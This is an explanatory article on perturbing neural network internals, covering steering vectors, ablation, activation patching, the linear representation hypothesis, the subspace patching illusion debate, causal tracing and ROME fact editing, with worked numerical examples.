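# Perturbing a neural network's internals to control its behaviour and the solution it learns

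## What can be changed inside a network, and when

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate steps of arithmetic. Perturbing its internals means changing some of those intermediate numbers, or the training that shapes them, so that the network behaves differently. A researcher might do this to stop a language model from flattering its users, or to find out which part of the model produces the flattery. The same intervention can serve both purposes, because changing a part and watching the output also tests what the part does.

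Much of this work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network rather than its inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, makes intervention part of the definition, so an analysis that only finds correlations inside a model does not count as mechanistic interpretability. It mainly covers the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude.

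### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write a paragraph, it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

The model starts by looking up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in the text, using a table that holds one vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, which every layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

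Each layer has two blocks. The attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. Heads are how information gets from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which some papers call a feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions.

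After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

The important thing about this layout is that the stream is a plain sum. If h₀ is the vector from the lookup table, then after layer L

h_L = h₀ + (all that the attention blocks have added) + (all that the MLP blocks have added).

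A researcher can isolate what one attention head added to the residual stream and subtract it. Elhage and colleagues point out that anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so something added at layer 10 should still be available to layer 30.

Before each block reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector, a step called normalisation. The effect of an added vector therefore depends on how large it is relative to everything else in the stream. Interpretability papers usually leave normalisation out of their equations, and the formulas below do too. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the single stream as the backbone of modern language models, but several recent models keep a handful of parallel streams, an arrangement called hyper-connections, and let each block read a learned mixture of them. These models have several residual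 vectors at each position, so an experimenter has to choose which to alter.

Researchers talk about directions in the stream rather than individual coordinates, such as its 412th number, because the coordinates have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Individual neurons do have special status, since the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. To get cleaner units, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild activations from a small number of active parts, and treat each part's direction as a candidate "feature".

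The matrices and the lookup table are the network's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The stream vectors, neuron values and head outputs are activations, which the network computes anew for each input.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 1.39 when p is 0.25 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient.

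### The basic operations

Here h is an activation, usually the residual stream at one layer and one position, and h′ is the same activation after the intervention. In a toy example where the stream has two numbers, h = (3, 1) and the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The dot product h·v measures how much of h lies along v. In this example it is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

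The simplest operation is adding a vector:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. With α = 2 the result is (3 + 1.2, 1 + 1.6) = (4.2, 2.6). The amount along v rises from 2.6 to 4.6, and the part of h at right angles to v stays the same. A negative α pushes h the other way. Researchers call v a steering vector when they use it like this to control behaviour. The operation requires only a vector and the ability to write to the activations. But it has the intended effect only if the property of interest varies along v at that layer and the later layers respond to the change.

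Projecting out a direction removes whatever the activation holds along it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

In the example, (h·v)v is 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08), which leaves (1.44, −1.08). The dot product of that with v is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so none of v remains. Unlike addition, projection changes each activation in proportion to how much of v it contains, and an activation with none is unchanged. (The formula assumes that v has length 1. For any other length, the subtracted term must be divided by v·v.) Projection is one kind of ablation. Another is to set the output of a whole component, such as a head, to zero or to its average over many inputs. Using the average often disrupts the network less, because an output of zero may never occur in normal use. Ablation disables a behaviour only if the behaviour depends on the deleted part and has no backup elsewhere. Later layers can also write v back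 into the stream, so keeping it out throughout requires projecting it out again after each of them.

Activation patching needs no direction at all. The researcher runs the network on a second input, saves an activation, and pastes it into the same place in the first run:

h′ = h_B

If an activation is (3, 1) on the first input and (1, 2) on the second, patching replaces (3, 1) with (1, 2) and the calculation continues from there. Suppose the first prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the second has "Colosseum" in place of "Eiffel Tower". If pasting one activation from the second run into the first changes the model's answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Barez and colleagues measure the effect as M(original run) − M(patched run), where M is a score computed from the output, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the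 logit for "Rome". They also use "patching" for replacing an activation with zero or an average, which other writers call ablation. Patching between prompts requires two runs whose activations correspond, so researchers tend to build pairs of prompts that differ in one detail.

Clamping holds something at a chosen value c, whatever the input. For a single neuron this just means overwriting its activation with c. For a direction of length 1 the formula is

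h′ = h + (c − h·v)v

With c = 5, the example becomes h + 2.4v = (4.44, 2.92), which has a component of exactly 5 along v. Setting c = 0 gives back the projection formula. Unlike addition, clamping removes differences between inputs along v. For example, a second input with activation (1, 2) has a component of 2.2 along v. Adding 2v to both activations gives components of 4.6 and 4.2, which keeps the difference between them. Clamping sets both to 5, so later layers can no longer use that difference. Clamping therefore makes most sense when the neuron or direction represents one thing and c is a value the rest of the network can handle.

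Masking a gradient works on learning and leaves the activations alone. An ordinary training step is w′ = w − ηg, where w is the list of weights, g the gradient and η a small number called the learning rate. The masked version is

w′ = w − η(m ⊙ g)

where m is a list of ones and zeros and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Say w = (1, 2), g = (0.5, −0.3) and η = 0.1. Without a mask the new weights are (0.95, 2.03). With m = (1, 0) they are (0.95, 2), because the second weight learns nothing from this step. A mask that never changes simply freezes some of the weights. In gradient routing the mask depends on the training example, so that chosen data can update only chosen parts of the network. This takes control of the training run and some way to label the data, and the part that remains open to updates needs enough capacity to fit the examples that it receives.

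### Three times to intervene

A researcher can change a model's activations while it runs. The weights stay the same, and the effect ends when the researcher stops applying the change. This makes it easy to try ten strengths of the change in an afternoon, or to intervene at only some positions in a text. The method requires access to the activations, which someone who can only send text to a company's model and read the replies doesn't have.

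The second option is a lasting edit to the weights. *Steer2Edit* (2026) describes weight editing as a way to get persistent changes in behaviour without full retraining. Some run-time operations have an exact equivalent as a weight edit. Many steps inside a transformer have the form Wh + b, where W is a matrix and b is a fixed vector called the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that adding αv to the output of such a step is the same as replacing b with b + αv. A steering vector that should apply to every input can therefore be stored in the model file. Projection can also be done by editing the weights. If each W that writes to the stream is replaced with W − v(vᵀW), and the biases and the lookup table are treated the same way, the stream never receives anything along v. Patching has no general equivalent, because the pasted activation comes from another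 run.

Xu and colleagues put steering and weight changes into one formula. If training or editing changes W by ΔW and b by Δb, then the output of the step changes by

Δh = ΔW h + Δb

Only the first term depends on the input. Steering uses only the second, so a fixed vector adds the same change for every input, whereas a change to the matrix can have a large effect on one input and none on another. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, ΔW has about 16.8 million entries, while a steering vector has 4,096. A LoRA adapter, which restricts ΔW to the product of two thin matrices and trains only those, has 65,536 entries if the matrices are 8 wide.

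The third option is to intervene during training. The same formulas can then have quite different consequences, because the gradient depends on the altered activations. If a researcher clamps a neuron, the weights that feed it get no gradient through it, since changing them no longer affects anything downstream. Adding a vector to a finished model produces more of a behaviour, but adding it during training and removing it afterwards can leave the model with less of that behaviour than it would otherwise have learned. Suppose that fitting the training data requires a component of 4.6 along v, and the network currently produces 2.6. If the researcher adds the missing 2 throughout training, the gradient does not push the weights to produce it, and the network is back at 2.6 when the vector is removed. Barez and colleagues call this method preventative steering. Real training is more complicated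 than this example, so whether the method works has to be tested by experiment.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies ways of changing a language model's behaviour by what the user modifies: prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations. All three alter activations, but adding a steering vector can create activations that no text would produce, and the layers above may not handle those well. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset, lets the researcher choose the examples but not where in the network the change occurs. Ostermann and colleagues also consider full fine-tuning hard to undo, whereas a user can delete a prompt, switch off a steering vector or detach a LoRA adapter.

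### Two solutions to the same data

Training rewards a network for fitting its data, which it can usually do in more than one way. The network's solution is the internal procedure it learns.

Addition on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, has 144 possible sums. If two networks are trained on 100 of them, one might store the answers like a lookup table, while the other learns to add the numbers and subtract 12 when the total exceeds 12. Both would score 100% in training. On the 44 sums not used in training, the second network would get every answer right, while the first would get about four right if it guessed evenly among the twelve hours.

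A network can get the same training score by memorising the examples or by learning the rule behind them. Which solution it learns depends on other factors, such as the starting weights, the length of training, or a penalty on large weights. Some small networks memorise first and learn the rule much later, a change known as grokking. Barez and colleagues relay one explanation, that the two solutions compete and a penalty on large weights favours the rule because it fits the training data more efficiently.

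A held-out test will reveal the lookup table, but not every difference between solutions. A third network might treat the numbers as angles and rotate one by the other, the way a clock hand moves. It would agree with the add-and-subtract network on all 144 sums, so we could tell them apart only by looking inside or by applying a perturbation that breaks one procedure but not the other.

The timing of an intervention matters most here. The finished lookup-table network has only memorised answers, so there is little reason to expect that adding a vector to it will supply the missing 44. An intervention during training can change which solution the network learns, by making memorising harder or the rule easier to find.

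The same ambiguity arises in language models, where the stakes are much higher. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. Both behaviours fit the training examples, but only the first leaves the model safe to ask about other subjects, such as car brakes.

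## Theory: why a perturbation can move behaviour, and what it proves

### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding one fixed vector to every activation can only control politeness if politeness corresponds to roughly the same direction in every text. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In the strong version that Barez and colleagues describe, it holds for every concept, so an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions:

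h ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

φ₁ might be the direction for politeness, and a₁ the amount of politeness in this text. In the weak version, only some concepts are represented this way.

The hypothesis contains a claim about reading and a claim about writing. The reading claim is that the dot product h·φ measures how strongly the concept is present. The writing claim is that adding φ makes the model behave as if there were more of it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the second claim, taken from Park and colleagues: for a yes-or-no attribute m with direction φ,

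Pr(m = 1 | h + αφ) > Pr(m = 1 | h).

A model can store far more concepts than its stream has dimensions, because the concepts' directions only need to be nearly at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that the number of concepts a model can store grows exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each one. Storing concepts this way causes some interference between them. If two directions φ₁ and φ₂ of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, adding 5φ₁ also raises the reading along φ₂ by 0.5.

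Decent evidence supports the weak version. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark that found linear representations of place and time, and work by Marks and Tegmark in which a simple linear probe (a small classifier trained on a model's activations) separated true statements from false ones across many topics. The strong version looks false. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples and call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. For instance, a model might represent the hours on a clock face as points on a circle, in which case no single direction leads from each hour to the next. Braun (2025) argues in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that this kind of mismatch is why steering works on some behaviours and fails on others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*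 (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses with different criteria for when two representations are the same.

### Small pushes and large ones

Let F(h) be a score computed from the output, such as the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". All the layers after h are folded into F. Let g be the gradient of F with respect to h, which lists how fast the score rises as each number in the activation rises. (The gradient in training is taken with respect to the weights instead.) Adding αv changes the i-th number by αvᵢ, which changes the score by about gᵢαvᵢ. Summing over all the numbers gives

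F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + α(g·v).

With g = (0.5, −0.2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), g·v is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a push of strength 2 should raise the score by about 0.28. In this approximation, a vector at right angles to g does not change the score, however long it is.

The approximation treats the gradient as constant, but the gradient itself changes as h moves. The next term in the series corrects for this:

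F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + α(g·v) + ½α²(vᵀHv)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how each entry of the gradient changes with each entry of h. Suppose g·v = 0.5 and vᵀHv = −0.1. The predicted change is then 0.5α − 0.05α². At α = 1 this is 0.45, close to the straight-line prediction of 0.5. At α = 5 it is 1.25 instead of 2.5, and at α = 10 it is zero. At α = −1 it is −0.55, so pushing away from a behaviour changes the score by a different amount than pushing towards it with the same strength. At high strengths the later terms of the series also matter, so a prediction from the first two becomes unreliable.

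Normalisation is one source of curvature. Suppose the stream has length 10, with no component along v, and normalisation rescales it to length 1. After a push of size α along v, the normalised stream has a component of α/√(100 + α²) along v, and the rest of it has length 10/√(100 + α²). At α = 1 these are 0.10 and 0.995. At α = 10 both are 0.71. At α = 100 they are 0.995 and 0.10, so the push dominates what the stream encoded about the text. This fits the observation, which Braun cites from earlier work, that strong steering degrades the writing. How much curvature real models have along a steering vector has to be measured.

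The same expansion covers the other operations, since each of them displaces h by some amount δ and changes the score by about g·δ. Projecting out v gives −(h·v)(g·v). Researchers also patch along a single direction, copying from the second run only the part of the activation that lies along v. If Δ is the second run's activation minus the first run's, the change in the score is about

(v·Δ)(g·v).

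The first factor measures how much the two runs differ along v, and the second measures how strongly the output responds to changes along v. Patching a single neuron is the special case where v is that neuron's axis, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour on a given set of inputs, meaning that removing the component removes the behaviour. Steering tests whether the component is sufficient, meaning that switching it on produces the behaviour where it would otherwise be absent. A component can pass one test and fail the other.

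Take two units, a and b, that are both 1 when a request is harmful and both 0 otherwise. The model refuses when its output is 1. In one network either unit is enough, and in another both must be on:

| a | b | Either is enough: min(1, a + b) | Both are needed: max(0, a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, deleting either a or b alone changes nothing, so a researcher who deletes the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither has anything to do with refusal. Deleting both ends refusal, and switching on either one for a harmless request causes a refusal. Each unit is therefore sufficient for refusal but not necessary. In the second network, deleting either unit ends refusal, but switching on only one does nothing, so each unit is necessary but not sufficient.

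Gradients don't show how the first network depends on a and b. When both are 1, their sum is 2, and small changes to the sum leave the output at 1. The first-order estimate is therefore zero for deleting either unit or both, even though deleting both changes the output substantially.

A backup unit causes a similar problem. Suppose b is normally 0 and switches on only when a is missing. On ordinary inputs a alone produces the output, but deleting a has no effect because b takes over. Both kinds of redundancy occur in real networks, so an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the component.

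Ablation can also make something look specific to one behaviour when it isn't. Deleting something that every task depends on will stop a model from refusing, because the model can no longer write sentences. Researchers who claim that something is necessary for a particular behaviour therefore need to check that the model's other abilities survived its removal.

### Different vectors, same output

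Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that if adding a vector v makes a model more formal, this change in behaviour does not show that v is the model's direction for formality, because many other vectors would have had the same effect.

Suppose the stream has three numbers and the later layers read only the first two. Then v = (1, 0, 0) and v′ = (1, 0, 5) have identical effects at every strength, though the angle between them is about 79 degrees. For the general case, let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of all the logits, one row for each token in the vocabulary. To first order, steering changes the logits by αJv. If the later layers ignore some direction v₀, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

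J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv.

The same goes for v + 2v₀, v − 7v₀ and so on, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. This argument is approximate, and its error grows with α², as in the expansion above.

The algebra is sound, but it requires a direction that the later layers ignore. J has far more rows than columns (roughly 50,000 tokens against a few thousand stream dimensions), so in principle the output could respond to every direction. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and an exact equivalent would need a v₀ that the later layers ignore on all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate how many ignored directions there are from how activations vary over 200 prompts. They find appreciable variation in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B, and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But later layers could still respond to directions in which activations barely vary. For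 example, a unit that is always zero on ordinary text could change the output if someone perturbed it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the low-variation directions match the ones later layers ignore.

Their main experiment covers five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness. For each trait, they computed a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts, then added random vectors of length 1 at right angles to it. Classifiers scored the trait in the model's responses to 100 new prompts. Adding the random vector changed the scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They also compared each difference in means with the direction along which activations varied most. The two often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from −0.54 to 0.32,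 but their scores differed by at most 0.27 standard deviations. In one test across different kinds of prompt, however, the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness differed by about 0.7, which the paper attributes to noisy classifiers.

These comparisons are between two steered models, so two vectors that did nothing would also pass. The raw logits show that the later layers did respond to the extra vectors. Steering Llama towards formality moved its logits a distance of 119, and then adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as v moved them a further 64. In Qwen the figures were 44 and 41.

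The paper stresses that these shifts were smaller than the gap between steering with v and steering with an unrelated random vector, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. Geometry alone explains much of this. The difference between v and v + v₀ is as long as v, while the difference between v and an unrelated vector of equal length is about 1.41 times as long. We would therefore expect a ratio of 0.71 if the perpendicular directions were no different from any others. Qwen's ratios run from 0.67 to 0.73, and Llama's are somewhat lower.

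So the experiments support the claim that many vectors can produce similar scores for a trait while changing the output in other ways. This claim is weaker than the title suggests, but it still undermines the step from "v makes the model formal" to "v is how the model represents formality". Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a direction used to steer refusal need not be the only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

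### The subspace patching illusion

A component of a vector that has no effect on later layers does no harm when the vector is simply added to the activations. It can matter when patching along a direction v, because the effect then depends on the product (v·Δ)(g·v). The first factor measures the difference between the two runs along v, and the second measures how much a change along v affects the later layers. A component with no effect on later layers adds nothing to the second factor, but it can change the first, and another component of v then carries that difference to the later layers.

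*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows the result with a tiny network. The network takes a number x, sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and adds them with weights 0, 2 and 1, so the output is always x. The first unit is "causally disconnected" because its weight is zero. The second is "dormant" because it is always zero, though it would affect the output if it changed. The third carries x to the output.

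Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from a run on x = 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second mixed, (0.707, 0.707, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch makes the network behave exactly as if the input had been 5, without changing the unit that carries the input. The two runs differ by 4 in the first unit, so they differ by 2.83 along the mixed direction. Adding that difference back along the same direction adds 2 to the first unit and 2 to the second. This puts the network in a state that no input could have produced, in which the previously inactive second unit contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the output.

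Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" with the name that appears once. To find where the model tracks the order of the names, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction that changes the output as desired when patched. Patching the learned direction in layer 8's MLP block, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, cut the correct name's lead in logits by 46.7%. Patching the block's entire activation raised the lead by 8%.

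The matrix that leads out of that block maps 3,072 neurons to 768 stream dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations have no effect on its output. Removing the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions reduced its effect to 13.5%. A direction that DAS found in the residual stream kept most of its effect after a comparable removal. It cut the lead by 140.7% before the removal, which means that the wrong name usually scored higher than the right one, and by 127.5% afterward. The MLP result is especially suspicious because similar directions existed even after the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones.

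The illusion also affects research on where models store facts. ROME, a method for editing facts, makes a small change to an MLP block's output matrix, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that in a range of GPT-2 XL's layers, such an edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction. They also showed that this intervention almost entirely fails without its ignored part. This would explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that ROME works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

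Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, objected first in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects good directions. For example, the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that doesn't, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with the first part alone moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

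The patching formula in this calculation assumes a vector of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues specify a patch along the subspace that this part spans, which means rescaling it, and the output then reaches the full 5. (A footnote in the reply says that rescaling would make the loss larger, but by this arithmetic it makes the loss smaller.) Even so, the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones in this network. With a single output, only one direction is readable, so the mixed direction's readable part rescales to the same vector and also produces the full 5. The test can separate them in GPT-2's MLP block, which has 768 readable dimensions.

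The reply also disputes the evidence from GPT-2. Only 4.2% of the MLP patches flipped the model's answer, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. But a lead in logits can halve without changing any answers. The original paper had already addressed this objection by noting that several components usually share such a signal, and that three with this effect would flip the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiment on facts because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, which risks overfitting. That seems a fair criticism, though it does not apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

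The two groups also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues see the effect as a property of distributed representations rather than an illusion. Nothing keeps natural activations out of the directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have an ignored part. Makelov and colleagues concede that one could describe the MLP block as holding two signals that cancel. In the tiny network, patching along (0.707, −0.707, 0) lowers the output by 4, which exactly offsets the mixed direction's gain. But Makelov and colleagues consider this description unlikely for GPT-2, because it would have to hold for nearly every MLP block between two communicating components, whatever its weights.

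Two papers from late 2026 narrow the dispute. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of patching orthogonal parts of an activation add up, to first order, to the effect of patching all of it. In the tiny network, the three parts have effects of 4, −4 and 4, which sum to the whole activation's effect of 4. If a part has a larger effect than the whole, the remainder must have an opposing effect, and the part is not necessarily a purer version of the concept.

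They tested this on fourteen models, patching the last state before the output. The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer, and the patches it learned often had a larger effect than patching the whole state. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the effect was three times as large. Changing only the objective, so that DAS aimed to match the whole state's effect, removed most of the excess. The size of a learned patch's effect is therefore poor evidence that the patch has found what the network uses.

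To find out how often hidden pathways matter, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters and checked which patches relied on them. The planted pathways were silent on every test prompt. When the task was choosing "he" or "she" and the pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways. On subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2's own signal is strong, at most 7% of DAS's successes in GPT-2 did.

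In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a version of DAS that had to avoid the most obvious directions, where the check flagged about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. The low rate elsewhere is only partly reassuring, because the check caught 80 to 94% of the cases that used planted pathways visible in individual neurons, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

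Nobody seriously disputes that a patch can succeed through a pathway the network does not normally use, or that optimisation can find such pathways. How often this happens in unmodified models remains open. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream, which the model's other signals cannot bypass at the patched position. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and chooses subspaces that vary nearly independently instead of those with the largest effect.

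### Decodable, influential and used

The tiny network's three units illustrate three claims that are easy to confuse. x is decodable from the first unit, since a probe could read it there perfectly, but nothing downstream depends on that unit. The second unit is causally influential, since setting it to 2 would raise the output by 4, but a probe could read nothing about x from it, and it plays no part in normal operation. Only the third unit is used, because it varies with the input and the output depends on that variation.

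| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads a property from an activation | The property is decodable there | Whether anything downstream responds to it |
| Adding a vector produces a behaviour | The vector is influential, and sufficient at that strength | Whether the model normally produces the behaviour this way, and whether other vectors would work as well |
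| Ablating a component ends a behaviour and spares other abilities | The component is necessary on those inputs | Whether it is sufficient |
| Ablating a component changes nothing | The network can manage without it | Whether it does the job when present |
| Patching a whole activation changes the answer | That place carries a difference that later layers respond to | Which part of the activation matters |
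| Patching a learned direction changes the answer | The direction is influential | Whether the network uses it on ordinary inputs |

Several of these results are needed together to show that a network uses a direction. The direction should vary with the property on ordinary inputs. Patching along it should still change behaviour after the part that later layers ignore is removed, and the effect should be no larger than that of patching the whole activation. The patch should also keep later layers' activations within their normal range. Ablating the direction can add support, but if ablation has no effect, the network may still use the direction and have a redundant mechanism that compensates for its loss.

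How much of this matters depends on the purpose. Liu and Chen note that unnatural computation may be acceptable if the claim is only that a subspace is sufficient to control behaviour. An influential vector is enough for making a chatbot politer, provided the side effects are tolerable, but finding out whether a model is lying requires identifying what the model actually uses.

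## Swapping, deleting and overwriting components to find where a behaviour is held

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for finding how a cause produces its effect. For example, if a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, the drug may affect their recovery both directly and through the aspirin. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language models, with a neuron or an attention head in place of the aspirin. The study is an early example of activation patching.

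They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a "he"-to-"she" ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of the swap is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

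GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. Swapping ten of them had as much effect on the model's bias as swapping all 144, and the first six that the selection procedure picked were all in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other heads pushed the opposite way and partly cancelled the total effect, so this match doesn't show that the bias sits in those ten heads alone. The apparent location also depended on the kind of component. In a separate test on individual neurons, the strongest effects came from the word embeddings and the first layer, not the middle of the network.

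### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) took the same approach to facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves every activation. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
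2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one layer and one position with its value from the clean run. The later layers then continue as usual.

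The tracing effect of that activation is

P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run).

If restoring one activation brought the probability back up to 0.5, its effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the third run for every layer and position maps where clean information is enough to recover the answer. Restoring the output of a single MLP block usually has little effect, so researchers restore a window of five or ten neighbouring layers at once, which makes the map less precise about which layer matters.

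Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. Restoring the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model produces its answer there.

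This led to the hypothesis that, when the model recalls a fact, MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, and attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt.

### Editing a fact with ROME

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact by changing one matrix. They treat the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a lookup table. The neuron values at the last token of the subject are the key k, and the vector that the block adds to the stream is the value v = Wk.

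Suppose the aim is to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. The key k\* is an average of the neuron values for "Space Needle" after various short random texts. Gradient descent then finds v\*, the block output that makes "Paris" most probable, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The last step changes W so that k\* leads to v\*, while other keys keep their old values as far as possible:

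Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the difference between the value the edit should produce and the value W produces now. C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia, that records which keys are common in ordinary text.

Suppose W is the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and the edit should send k\* = (1, 1) to v\* = (3, 1). The gap is (2, 0). If C is also the identity, the formula changes W's top row from (1, 0) to (2, 1) and leaves the bottom row alone. The new matrix sends (1, 1) to (3, 1) and still returns (1, −1) unchanged, because that key is at right angles to k\*. But the outputs for keys that overlap with k\* change, so (1, 0) now goes to (2, 0). If keys like (1, 0) are common, C has a larger first entry, and the formula changes their outputs less. With that entry at 4, the top row becomes (1.4, 1.6). The new matrix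 still sends (1, 1) to (3, 1), but (1, 0) moves only to (1.4, 0).

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements paired with the true ones. On 7,500 of these, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited prompts, but only 40.4% on the similar subjects. ROME edits work in one direction, so changing the model's answer about where the Space Needle is does not change its answer about which landmark Seattle is famous for.

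They also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. On average across many facts, edits generalised best when made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had found large early effects. They took this as evidence that the MLP blocks in those layers store the facts.

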